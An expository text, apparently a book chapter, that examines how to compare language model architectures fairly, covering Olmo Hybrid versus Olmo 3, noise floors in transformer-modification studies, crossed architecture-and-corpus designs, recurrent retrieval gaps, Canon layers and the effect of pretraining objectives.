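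Olmo Hybrid and the transformer Olmo 3 each trained on nearly six trillion tokens. Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its final MMLU score with 49% fewer. Their final losses look much closer, averaging 2.14 for Olmo Hybrid and 2.17 for Olmo 3 over eleven kinds of held-out text. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a difference of 0.03 nats can correspond to a couple of trillion tokens.

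Both models then went through mid-training, a further stage on a smaller and different mixture of text. The scores before and after it were:

| Group of tests | Olmo 3, pretrained | Olmo Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Olmo Hybrid, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
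| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

After pretraining, Olmo Hybrid trailed Olmo 3 by 2.5 points on code and 1.7 on general questions. After mid-training, it led in all five groups. Someone who tested only the pretrained models might have concluded that recurrent layers are bad for code. For some skills, the extra text mattered far more than the architecture. Mid-training raised Olmo 3's mathematics score by 36.5 points, while changing the architecture added 3.7 points before mid-training and 1.4 after it.

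Merrill and colleagues also used four tests that were not used to develop Olmo 3. After mid-training, Olmo Hybrid led on two of them, by 6.5 points on a harder version of MMLU and 2.7 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It trailed by 0.1 points on the other two, which cover programming and mathematics. Each model was pretrained only once, so gaps of a point or less, including the 0.8 points on code, could be chance.

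The comparison was close but not exact. These differences remained:

- Olmo Hybrid's pretraining text was an improved mixture that the team had made for the larger Olmo 3 32B. Early trial runs on the original mixture showed similar trends near the beginning of training.
- Its learning rate followed a smooth curve, while Olmo 3's had changed in stages. The two were close for most of training.
- It had 30 attention heads (parallel units within a layer) instead of 32, and 7.0 billion weights instead of 6.8 billion. With 32 heads it would have had 7.7 billion weights and trained more slowly than Olmo 3.
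- In mid-training it used slightly more filtered text and batches twice as large, and the team merged the results of two separate runs, as they had for Olmo 3 32B.

The change of text is the most serious difference, because better text could produce the same saving in tokens. Merrill and colleagues dealt with it by training smaller models under matched conditions. They built transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet networks and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to about a billion weights, all with the same text and optimiser settings. They measured each one's loss at five points in training, after a short phase in which the learning rate fell to zero. Then they fitted this formula to the 35 measurements for each architecture:

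L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. A smaller B means that the design gets more out of each token. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. If the other terms are equal, two models of the same size reach the same loss when B/D^β is the same for both, so the transformer needs

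(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

times as many tokens. The full fit, which lets the other terms differ, gives 1.7 for models of seven billion weights. The 35% saving in the large run corresponds to a factor of 1.5. The small runs therefore support the large one, and they had no difference in text to explain the gain.

The evidence is weaker than the narrow intervals suggest. When the researchers let the exponents vary too, the intervals for the two architectures largely overlapped. For a training run of 10²² arithmetic operations, they project a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the interval for the difference includes zero. The small models also had the same width and the same number of layers and heads, but not exactly the same number of weights.

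The choice of recurrent layer also matters. A hybrid with Mamba-2, another recurrent design, beat the transformer at the six smaller sizes but lost to it at the largest, so a test at one size would have been misleading. Merrill and colleagues connect the success of Gated DeltaNet to computations that a hybrid can represent but a transformer can't. Training was also more stable, with fewer sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates the algorithm called for, and they suggest this contributed.

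Their comparison on long texts shows how easy it is to change something besides the architecture. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. But the researchers had used different methods to adapt the two models to long inputs. With Olmo 3's method, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9, which cut its lead from 14 points to 6. The researchers didn't try the newer method on Olmo 3. They expected it to suit hybrids particularly well, which may be right, but it could have helped the transformer too.

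### Nineteen modifications and a noise floor

Many researchers propose small modifications to the transformer and report that they improve it. Narang and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 of these modifications in one code library and trained them all on C4 with the same settings. Most did not help. Those that did were mainly small changes, such as a different activation function, changes that made the model bigger or slower, or changes first developed in the library the team was using. The team contacted twelve of the inventors, and the six who replied all confirmed that the reimplementation was correct. Narang and colleagues concluded that improvements may often depend on details of the original code.

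In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer proposals. They tested 19 modifications (their count of 20 includes the unmodified transformer). Each model had 1.2 billion weights and was trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings. The score was the average accuracy on twelve tests, including HellaSwag, MMLU, WinoGrande and LAMBADA.

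Three training runs of the unmodified transformer with different seeds scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, a mean of 48.29% with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. That standard deviation is the noise floor. Each modification's z is its gain or loss divided by the standard deviation, and a z beyond 2 in either direction counts as a nominal effect. Six modifications helped, six hurt, and seven were indistinguishable from the unmodified model.

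With 19 comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one such effect about 62% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁹ = 0.62). Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. Two gains and five of the six losses remained significant. The larger gain, 0.9 points, came from Softpick, which sets attention weights below the average to exactly zero. The other, 0.7 points, came from HybridNorm, which changes where the network rescales its internal numbers. When they trained a model with HybridNorm and three billion weights, training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 with all three seeds.

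Even these two gains are less certain than they appear after the correction. The calculation treats 0.21 as the true standard deviation, but three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation accurately. A t-test that allows for this gives HybridNorm a p-value of about 0.11 before any correction. The evidence for Softpick is better, because Zhao and colleagues trained it three times and every run beat every run of the unmodified transformer. The p-value for that comparison is 0.0053, but it becomes 0.10 after multiplying by 19, so Softpick is promising but not proven. The three worst modifications lost between 6 and 16 points, and those losses remain significant under any of these calculations.

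A noise floor measured on an average score is also too low for the individual tests. Zhao and colleagues trained the unmodified model again on a different make of chip, with the same code and text. The two averages were 48.20% and 48.21%, but the scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, differed by 2.9 points and those on WinoGrande by 2.1. Explaining a failure on one test therefore requires measuring the noise on that test.

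Seven modifications that had scored above the unmodified model at 1.2 billion weights did so again at three billion, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. These results are weaker confirmation than they appear, because all seven comparisons use the same single run of the unmodified model. If that run scored low by chance, all seven gains are too large. All seven were larger than at 1.2 billion weights, which is what an unlucky run would produce. The order of the seven changed a lot between the two sizes, and Softpick fell from first to sixth.

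### Failures that validation loss understated

Many architecture studies rank designs by validation loss, the loss on held-out text from the training corpus, because it is cheap and precise. Zhao and colleagues found that this would have badly underrated two failures:

| Design | Validation loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified transformer | 2.489 | 48.3% |
| Sigmoid Attention | 2.547 | 32.2% |
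| Scalable-Softmax | 2.563 | 42.1% |
| AttnRes | 2.817 | 42.2% |

The standard transformer uses a function called softmax to turn the scores from comparing tokens into attention weights that add up to one. Sigmoid Attention computes each weight separately, so the weights need not add up to one. Scalable-Softmax multiplies the scores by a learned factor and the logarithm of the text's length before applying softmax. AttnRes leaves attention as it is and changes how each layer combines the outputs of earlier layers.

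All three modified models had higher loss and lower accuracy than the unmodified model, but the increases in loss did not match the drops in accuracy. Accuracy fell by about six points with both AttnRes and Scalable-Softmax, although loss rose more than four times as much with AttnRes. Sigmoid Attention had the lowest loss of the three and by far the worst accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues explain the Sigmoid Attention result by looking at LAMBADA, where accuracy fell from 42% to nearly zero. To supply the last word of a passage, a model usually has to pick out one earlier word, and without softmax the attention weights seem to spread too thinly to do that. Predicting the common words that dominate the average loss doesn't require this skill, so a model can lose it and still have a good loss. This explains only part of the drop in average accuracy. LAMBADA is one of twelve tests, so its fall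 lowers the average by about 3.5 points, but the average fell by 16. The other eleven tests must have lost about 14 points each on average, more than the 3 to 8 points that the paper gives for them.

The 2021 study by Narang and colleagues also found that architectures with similar pretraining losses can score very differently after fine-tuning. Transparent attention, one of the modifications they tested, ended pretraining with a loss of 1.874, compared with 1.838 for the standard transformer. After fine-tuning, it scored 54.3 on SuperGLUE, compared with 71.7 for the standard transformer. Across all the variants, the rank correlation between loss and fine-tuned score was 0.87 for SuperGLUE and 0.69 for answering factual questions. Loss is therefore reasonable for a first selection of architectures, but it is a poor substitute for running the test in question.

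### What the same corpus leaves open

Zhao and colleagues used the same training recipe for every modification and tuned none of them, because they wanted to know which ones help when dropped into a standard model. So we don't know how well Sigmoid Attention would do with settings chosen for it. The team also simplified some of the modifications. HyperConnections, which splits the path between layers into several parallel streams, lost two points, but the team's code left out the part that mixes the streams on the way into each layer. Its inventors had reported gains in much larger models, and those gains may depend on the missing part or on the scale.

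Two models can also be trained on the same corpus in a form that suits only one of them. Sigmoid Attention and Scalable-Softmax were designed for long texts, but Zhao and colleagues cut their text into pieces of 1,024 tokens, which are too short to show any advantage the designs might have on long texts. The test still shows that both designs did badly on short texts.

The corpus may favour the older architecture. Developers choose their mixture of text by training many small models and keeping what works, and those models usually have the architecture the developers already use. Warner and colleagues chose ModernBERT's mixture this way. A new architecture trained on such a mixture is therefore trained on text selected for the older one. Giving each architecture its own best mixture would remove this bias, but the two would no longer share a corpus.

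Most matched comparisons also change several parts of the architecture at once. ModernBERT differs from older encoders in its position encoding, its activation function and its use of local attention in two of every three layers, among other things. Antoun and colleagues could show that the new design beat RoBERTa's when both were trained on the same French text, but not which part was responsible. To find out, someone would have to add or remove the parts one at a time and compare each effect with the noise floor.

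If both architectures fail the test, a matched comparison provides very little evidence about the cause. The corpus may lack what the test requires, or neither architecture may be able to learn it, and more seeds or better tuning won't distinguish these explanations. The next experiment has to change the pretraining text for both networks.

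## When the better architecture depends on the corpus

Training each architecture on each corpus is called a crossed design. Two architectures and two corpora require four models, all trained with the same objective and number of tokens, tuned with equal care, and scored on the same test. The four scores show whether one architecture is better with both corpora or whether its advantage depends on the pretraining text.

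### Calculating an interaction

Let S(A, 1) be the score of architecture A after training on corpus 1, and name the other three scores in the same way. The interaction is B's advantage over A on corpus 2 minus its advantage on corpus 1:

I = [S(B, 2) − S(A, 2)] − [S(B, 1) − S(A, 1)]

If I is zero, B's advantage over A is the same on both corpora. Rearranging the terms gives I = [S(B, 2) − S(B, 1)] − [S(A, 2) − S(A, 1)], so I is also how much more B gains than A when the corpus changes from 1 to 2.

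Suppose that two architectures take a dialogue test after training on either of two corpora. (These scores are invented.)

| | Encyclopedia and news text | Mixed text | Gain from mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 52 | 71 | 19 |
| Architecture B | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| B's advantage | 8 | 1 | −7 |

The interaction is −7. A paper might introduce architecture B, train it on mixed text, and compare it with an older model of architecture A trained on encyclopedia and news text. It would report a gain of 20 points, from 52 to 72. If we change the architecture first and then the corpus, the score goes from 52 to 60 to 72, so the architecture accounts for 8 points and the corpus for 12. If we change the corpus first, the score goes from 52 to 71 to 72, and the architecture accounts for only 1 point. Neither order is more correct. Averaging them credits the architecture with 4.5 points,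 but that doesn't help anyone choose a model, because switching to B gains 8 points for someone who has only encyclopedia and news text and 1 point for someone with mixed text.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of the scores. An architecture that always removes a quarter of the errors would gain 12 points from a starting score of 52 but only about 7 from a starting score of 71. That is an interaction in points but not in the share of errors removed. In the example above, B removes 17% of A's errors on one corpus and 3% on the other, so the interaction remains on both scales. A reversal, where A scores higher on one corpus and B on the other, remains on every scale that keeps scores in the same order. Olmo Hybrid's deficit on code, which became a small lead after mid-training, may have been such a reversal.

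An interaction is harder to measure than the gap between two models because it combines four noisy scores instead of two. If each score varies independently with a standard deviation of σ, the gap has a standard deviation of √2 × σ and the interaction has one of 2σ. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the gap takes twice as many models and twice as many runs of each, so four times as much training.

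### Three transformers on two small corpora

Vaira and colleagues compared Britannica with BabyLM in a crossed design, training several large networks on each corpus. The table gives the BabyLM score minus the Britannica score for both seeds, so a positive number means BabyLM was the better training text.

| Network and training text | BLiMP, first seed | BLiMP, second seed | Entity Tracking, first seed | Entity Tracking, second seed |
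|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 10 million words | +8.19 | +7.97 | −8.38 | −8.05 |
| GPT-2, 10 million words | +7.73 | +8.19 | −8.02 | −16.49 |
| GPT-J, 10 million words | +5.99 | +7.22 | −12.29 | −4.59 |
| Llama, 37 million words | +8.76 | +8.83 | −2.34 | −1.52 |
| GPT-2, 37 million words | +10.16 | +9.61 | −13.70 | +7.44 |

On BLiMP, the grammar test, every network scored 6 to 10 points higher when trained on BabyLM text. The interactions are small, so this gain hardly depended on which of these networks was trained. With 37 million words, for example, GPT-2 gained 1.40 points more than Llama with the first seed and 0.78 points more with the second.

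On Entity Tracking, the same calculation gives −11.36 with the first seed and +8.96 with the second. A researcher who ran only the first seed might have concluded that GPT-2 benefits much more than Llama from encyclopedic text, and one who ran only the second would have concluded the opposite. The results vary too much between seeds to show whether architecture and corpus interact.

All three networks are transformers, so the table doesn't show how a recurrent network would respond to the two corpora. The networks also differ in size and in how long they were trained. Llama had 360 million weights and the other two had 705 million, and GPT-2 went through the text six times while the others went through it four times. Other crossed experiments also vary more than architecture. Feng and colleagues trained both GPT-2 and RoBERTa on their corpora, but GPT-2 learns to predict the next word and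 RoBERTa learns to predict hidden words, so a difference between them could come from the training objective.

### Eleven architectures on familiar and unfamiliar text

Developers usually compare architectures by training them on a mixture of many kinds of text and testing them on more of the same mixture. In *How Does Sequence Modeling Architecture Influence Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that this hides the architectures' differences. They compared eleven architectures this way, each with about 110 million weights: two standard transformers, a transformer whose attention covers only the last 256 tokens, a hybrid, and seven recurrent networks, including Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. They trained each on 100 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a public collection with seven sources: two sets of web pages, arXiv papers, books, GitHub code,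 Stack Exchange questions and Wikipedia. Architectures with similar training losses also had similar losses on held-out text from the mixture.

They then trained the same architectures on only the two sets of web pages and tested them on the arXiv, GitHub and Stack Exchange text. This time the architectures clearly differed in test loss at the same training loss. The two standard transformers had the lowest test loss, and the recurrent networks did worse to varying degrees. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with four architectures at 1.3 billion weights, and concluded that the architecture causes the deficit "independent of data or other factors".

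Their results don't support that wording. The gap appeared after training on web pages but not after training on the full mixture, so it depended on the data. The results do support the narrower claim that when all the models learn from the same web pages, differences between them on unfamiliar text come from the models and not from the corpus.

The comparison between the two settings has a further problem, because the researchers changed the training text and the test text together:

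| Training text | Tested on held-out text from all seven sources | Tested on arXiv, GitHub and Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| All seven sources | Architectures similar | Not reported |
| Two sets of web pages | Not reported | Standard transformers ahead |

The missing results would show whether the recurrent networks trained on all seven sources also trailed the transformers on the arXiv, GitHub and Stack Exchange text. If they did, the weakness would come from that kind of text, and an average over seven sources could have hidden it. That would support the claim that the gap doesn't depend on the training data. If they matched the transformers there, the right training text would have removed the gap. Testing the existing models again would have been enough to find out.

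Lu and colleagues also compared models at the same training loss rather than after the same number of tokens. This separates how well a model copes with unfamiliar text from how fast it learns, but a user with a fixed budget cares about both. Removing Mamba's convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, slowed training considerably but did not worsen the loss on unfamiliar text at a given training loss, so Lu and colleagues count the convolution as affecting only learning speed. They used the same learning rate for all the small models and report no repeated runs, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to tuning or chance.

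Their experiments on the cause of the gap are more convincing, because they changed one part of a transformer at a time. Unfamiliar text became harder to predict when they shortened the attention window, replaced the learned comparison between tokens with trainable constants, or made the attention weights more even. Changing how the model represents word order mostly affected how fast it learned. They concluded that a model needs to be able to pick out any earlier token.

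To test this, they built a network in which each attention unit takes information only from the earlier position with the highest attention weight. It came close to the standard transformer on unfamiliar text. The table compares it with the other designs at 1.3 billion weights. The last three columns show results on tests in which the model has to find information in a given text.

| Model | Average of 13 general tests | SWDE | SQuAD | FDA |
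|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 50.4 | 75.1 | 45.5 | 30.2 |
| Transformer, 256-token attention | 49.9 | 13.0 | 41.7 | 1.6 |
| Mamba-1 | 49.8 | 36.1 | 31.0 | 6.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 50.7 | 38.0 | 35.3 | 17.6 |
| One-position network | 49.3 | 68.2 | 43.8 | 27.0 |

Mamba-2 scored slightly higher than the standard transformer on the general tests, but the transformer scored almost twice as high as Mamba-2 on SWDE. The gap between the two architectures therefore depends on the test as well as the corpus.

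### Small training runs and abilities that no model learns

Similar scores may also mean that the experiment was too small to tell the architectures apart. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained transformers and recurrent networks at a scale common in academic studies, with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu or SlimPajama. Changing only the random seed moved scores by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, 3 on BoolQ and 9 on FDA. Most differences between architectures were no larger than these changes. Transformers still did better than recurrent networks at finding information in short texts.

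Some abilities didn't appear in any of the models. In one test, the model reads the birth years of three people, then three statements that each say a new person was born in the same year as one of the first three. It then has to give the birth year of one of the new people without writing down any intermediate steps. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time, and every model scored between 30% and 36%. If every architecture scores at chance, the test can't show which one would learn the ability more easily from better text.

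Allen-Zhu therefore also trained small networks, mostly under 100 million weights, on artificial text that gives them plenty of practice at one ability. In one task, the model reads a shuffled list of links between names, such as "x leads to y", and has to output the name that comes k steps after a given one. Transformers could follow the links two to four times as far as Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and gated linear attention, a simpler recurrent design. The same architectures had been indistinguishable on two-step questions after training on web text.

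This work also led Allen-Zhu to propose Canon layers, which give each token direct access to the three tokens before it. A transformer otherwise moves information between tokens only through attention, even when it needs just the previous word. If hₜ is the list of numbers that represents token t, a Canon layer replaces it with

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃

where the w's are learned weights and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Canon layers helped transformers clearly on the artificial tasks, but on web text at 1.3 billion weights the gain was generally too small to separate from the variation between seeds.

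### Sixty-four larger runs

Part 4.2 of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), reports 64 training runs of models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on one or two trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, a web corpus that Nvidia filtered and partly rewrote with a language model. Sixteen of the runs compare an ordinary transformer with one that has Canon layers, each at two learning rates. The score is the average accuracy on 13 tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and LAMBADA.

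| Weights and tokens | Transformer | Transformer with Canon layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 1.5 |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 0.8 |

The model with Canon layers did better in all eight comparisons at equal learning rates. If the layers made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 256. At 8 billion weights, it also reached the ordinary transformer's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer tokens. The Canon version encoded word order differently too, so these results measure the combined effect of both changes.

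Parts 4.1 and 4.2 used the same Canon layers, so the earlier result was not evidence that the layers don't work. But the larger study used both a better corpus and at least ten times as many tokens, and Allen-Zhu says either could have made the gain visible. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models with and without Canon layers in two more settings, 100 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC and a trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu.

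These gains are small compared with the effect of the corpus. Nvidia had trained transformers with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens of three corpora and reported an average over ten of the 13 tests. Allen-Zhu's runs at the same size show how much Canon layers change that average.

| Change, at 8 billion weights and 1 trillion tokens | Effect on the ten-test average |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu replaced by Nemotron-CC | +6.9 (53.2 to 60.1) |
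| DCLM replaced by Nemotron-CC | +3.1 (57.0 to 60.1) |
| Nvidia's training replaced by Allen-Zhu's, same corpus | about +2.5 (60.1 to 62.6) |
| Canon layers added | about +1.0 (62.6 to 63.6) |

Training a similar transformer with a different recipe gained more than twice as much as adding the new layers did, though part of this may come from differences in how the two teams ran the tests. The gap between a Canon model trained on Nemotron-CC and a published transformer trained on FineWeb-Edu is about 10 points, and the layers explain about one of them. We also don't know whether the layers would gain a point on FineWeb-Edu, because none of these studies trained a Canon model on it at this size.

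Two parts of an architecture can also interact. Gated DeltaNet has a more elaborate state update than gated linear attention, and in Part 4.2 it scored higher at every size, with 58.0 against 56.9 at 1.3 billion weights. After Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to both, Gated DeltaNet scored 59.4 and gated linear attention 59.7. Most of the advantage of the elaborate update seems to come from mixing neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers do directly. Someone who compared the two models only without Canon layers would have attributed the whole advantage to the update itself.

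The artificial tasks predicted this result. Allen-Zhu argues that such tasks are often a better way to compare architectures than web text, since each run costs 100 to 1,000 times less. However, Part 4.1 concluded that Canon layers never hurt, but at 1.3 billion weights Mamba-2 scored two to three points lower on MMLU with them than without them throughout the second half of training. Predictions about abilities that no web-trained model learns, such as following several links, can't yet be checked on web text of this kind.

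### Retrieval from a few hundred words

With Canon layers, both gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet scored higher than the transformers on the 13-test average at every size. Part 4.2 also includes a much simpler reading test. The input contains five sentences that each give a person's birth year, with unrelated Wikipedia text in between, and the model has to repeat the first person's year. Guessing among the five years would score 20%.

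Without the Wikipedia text, all 24 models scored at least 99%. With 500 tokens of it, the transformers still scored at least 99.5%, but the recurrent networks ranged from 72% at 1.3 billion weights to 98% at 8 billion. With 2,000 tokens, no recurrent network of any size scored above 73.3%. Scores on the 13 general tests are a poor guide to this difference. For example, at 8 billion weights, Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers averaged 67.9 on those tests and the transformer with Canon layers averaged 67.1, but with 2,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, Gated DeltaNet found the right year 68.2% of the time and the transformer 98.2%.

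In a more common test, the model must report a "magic number" hidden in a long text. Every model scored above 99% at 500 tokens, probably because such an odd sentence is easy to recognise as worth keeping. A birth year looks like any other detail in the surrounding text, and a recurrent network has to select what to keep before it processes the question.

The recurrent state is large enough to hold five names and years many times over, so Allen-Zhu thinks its size is unlikely to be the problem. More likely, recurrent networks have trouble learning what to store and how to read it back. Allen-Zhu doesn't rule out that a better mixture of text, or perhaps ten trillion tokens, would teach them to do this reliably. The artificial tasks in Part 4.1 give some reason for doubt, because even after plenty of practice at following links, recurrent networks struggled to reach 99% accuracy on one or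 two steps, while transformers got there quickly. But practice on artificial links differs from practice on ordinary text, and the direct experiment would be to add many retrieval examples to the web corpus and train both architectures on it.

### A regression over 92 published models

A full crossed design is expensive. One of Allen-Zhu's runs with 8 billion weights cost about $100,000. Comparing models that already exist is cheaper. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 openly available transformers with up to 110 billion weights and recorded each one's size, number of training tokens, design details and corpus make-up. For each of twelve benchmarks, they fitted a set of decision trees to predict the scores of language models left out of the fitting.

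Always guessing the median score gave an average error of 13.23 points on the hard ARC questions. Predicting from only the number of weights and training tokens lowered the error to 4.36, and adding the other features lowered it to 3.67. For LAMBADA, the same steps lowered the error from 16.89 to 9.51 and then to 6.85. Across the benchmarks, the extra features reduced the error by between 3% and 28%, but most of the improvement over guessing the median usually came from size and amount of training. These percentages don't separate the effect of the corpus from that of the architecture. For LAMBADA, the extra features that the procedure chose were the share of code in the corpus and whether the parts of each layer ran one after another or in parallel.

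For undisclosed corpora, Liu and colleagues estimated the make-up from what each model writes. Their method works as follows:

1. Give the model nothing except the marker for the start of a text, and let it write.
2. Choose each token at random according to the model's own probabilities, so that common kinds of text come up often and rare kinds seldom.
3. Collect 5,000 to 10,000 texts in this way.
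4. Have another language model sort them into web pages, code, academic writing, books, reference works and specialised data.

The reasoning is that a model that had learned its corpus perfectly would write texts in the same proportions. One of the researchers checked the sorting by labelling texts by hand, and agreed with the classifier on 85.8% of them. The researchers checked the method as a whole by comparing the models' writing with the real corpus for models trained on three open corpora. The correlation was 0.92 for the share of web text, 0.83 for reference works, 0.82 for academic writing and 0.68 for code, but only 0.37 for books. It was 0.21 for the length of the texts, so the method reveals little about document structure. Many models shared the same three corpora, so these correlations are less certain than if each model had a different corpus. The method suits only base models,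 because fine-tuning changes what a model writes.

Liu and colleagues report that the share of code was among the most influential features other than size. More code went with better programming scores and, above roughly 20% to 25%, with worse scores on language tests. Design choices that don't affect size had minor effects. Corrected for the tendency of noisy results to look large, the effect was about 0.015 for the most common modern way of encoding word order and 0.023 for the usual method of rescaling numbers inside the network, which would be 1.5 and 2.3 points if a score of 1 is perfect accuracy.

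The researchers checked the findings about corpora by training transformers with 460 million weights on different mixtures. The results mostly agreed with the predictions, although they trained the models on only 10 billion tokens. They did not run a similar check for architecture, so the finding that design matters little comes only from the published models.

That evidence has several weaknesses. Developers tend to adopt new designs and better corpora at about the same time, so a regression can attribute the effect of one to the other. Few people train an old architecture on a new corpus, so some cells of the crossed design are nearly empty, and no statistical method can recover an interaction from models that nobody trained. Developers are also more likely to release models that did well.

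Seventeen of the 92 models are versions of Pythia, which have much the same design and training text and differ mainly in size. Unless each family falls entirely in the fitting set or entirely in the test set, the extra features may improve the predictions simply by identifying the family.

The finding that architecture has small effects also applies only to differences among transformers. Liu and colleagues excluded recurrent networks, so their results don't conflict with the large retrieval gaps that Lu and colleagues and Allen-Zhu found. Liu and colleagues also excluded encoders such as BERT, and all 92 of their models were trained to predict the next token, so comparing them cannot show how much of a score depends on the training objective.

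## Separating the training objective from the architecture

Two networks with the same architecture can learn different skills from the same text if one is trained to continue sentences and the other to fill in blanks. Developers often introduce a new architecture and a new objective in the same model, so a difference in results that seems to come from the architecture may come from the objective.

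### One sentence under three objectives

Take the sentence "The dog that chased the cats was tired."

Under next-word prediction, the network predicts each word from the words before it. After "The dog that chased the cats", it should give "was" a high probability, even though the nearest noun is plural and suggests "were". Learning that the verb depends on "dog" therefore improves its predictions. Training lowers the average surprise at each token, which rewards anything that helps to continue a text, so a network trained this way can generate text. It isn't trained to predict an earlier word from later ones, such as "dog" from "was tired". GPT-2 and almost all chatbots were trained with next-word prediction.

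Under masked-word prediction, the trainers hide a random share of the tokens, often between 15% and 50%, and the network recovers them from the words on both sides. With two words hidden, it reads "The ___ that chased the ___ was tired". "Chased" suggests an animal in the first blank, and "was" shows that the animal is singular. If M is the set of hidden positions, training minimises

L_masked = −Σ ln P(xᵢ | the text with the tokens in M hidden), summed over i in M

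BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT learned by predicting masked words from the text on both sides. This objective encourages a network to learn how the context on both sides constrains a word, which helps in judging whole sentences, but it gives the network little practice at writing from left to right.

Replaced-token detection, which ELECTRA and DeBERTaV3 use, adds a second network, the generator, which fills the blanks with guesses. The main network then judges whether each word is the original. Suppose the generator guesses "dogs" for the first blank and "cats" for the second. The main network reads "The dogs that chased the cats was tired" and should mark "dogs" as replaced and the other seven words as original. It learns to notice words that are plausible but slightly wrong, and it never has to produce a word. The developers discard the generator after pretraining.

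The objectives also produce different numbers of predictions from the same text. A thousand tokens yield about a thousand next-word predictions and a thousand judgements about replaced tokens, but only 300 masked-word predictions if the trainers hide 30% of the tokens.

In an idealised mathematical treatment, *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) describes next-word and masked-word prediction as differing only in the context each prediction can use. In a real transformer, that difference also changes the attention pattern. A next-word network that could attend to the next word would copy it, so designers restrict its attention to earlier tokens. A masked-word network can attend in both directions. Most studies of the objective therefore change the attention pattern too.

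### Objectives inside architecture comparisons

DeBERTaV3 outperformed ModernBERT when both were trained on the same French text, but its lead may reflect the training objective as well as the architecture. DeBERTaV3 learned by replaced-token detection and ModernBERT by masked-word prediction. If ModernBERT matched DeBERTaV3 after training with replaced-token detection, its architecture would not explain the gap. The older RoBERTa-style model in the same study also learned by masked-word prediction, so comparing it with ModernBERT is a fairer test of architecture.

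### Pretraining on the task's own text

BERT and its successors combined new objectives with large corpora, so their success didn't show how much each contributed. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, took the large corpus away. They used ten classification datasets with between 27 megabytes and 1.4 gigabytes of text each. For each dataset they did the following:

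1. They took the texts of the training examples without their labels and joined them in random order.
2. They pretrained an ELECTRA model with 14 million weights on that text alone, starting from random weights.
3. They fine-tuned it on the same examples with the labels.

For comparison, they fine-tuned a model with no pretraining, one pretrained on an equally large random sample of Wikipedia, and the published ELECTRA, which had learned from books and all of Wikipedia, about 16 gigabytes. These are the accuracies on six of the datasets:

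| Task | Text (MB) | No pretraining | Wikipedia sample | Task's own text | Books and Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 27 | 91.75 | 93.51 | 94.34 | 93.72 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 43 | 82.93 | 89.16 | 90.66 | 90.34 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 65 | 65.49 | 78.64 | 78.39 | 82.29 |
| Paraphrases with scrambled words (PAWS) | 139 | 50.00 | 97.42 | 97.53 | 97.30 |
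| Connecting words between sentences (Discovery) | 293 | 17.00 | 22.47 | 22.38 | 24.55 |
| Topics of forum answers (Yahoo) | 461 | 61.94 | 64.37 | 65.26 | 64.55 |

Models pretrained on the task's own text beat the published one on seven of the ten datasets. Krishna and colleagues express the result as a share of the published model's gain:

benefit = (own text − no pretraining) / (books and Wikipedia − no pretraining)

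The average benefit was 103.7%, but this ratio exaggerates small differences. On a dataset of Wikipedia topics where the model without pretraining already scored 98.59%, a lead of 0.11 points counts as a benefit of 121%. All seven leads were under one point. In another experiment, the researchers split QQP into two random halves and pretrained a model on each. One model scored about 84.5% and the other about 88.6%, whichever half they used for fine-tuning. Random halves of one dataset should be equally useful, so this four-point gap is probably due to chance. It is more than ten times the 0.3-point lead on QQP in the table. These results support the claim that the two kinds of pretraining were about equally good on most of these tasks, but not that the task's own text was better.

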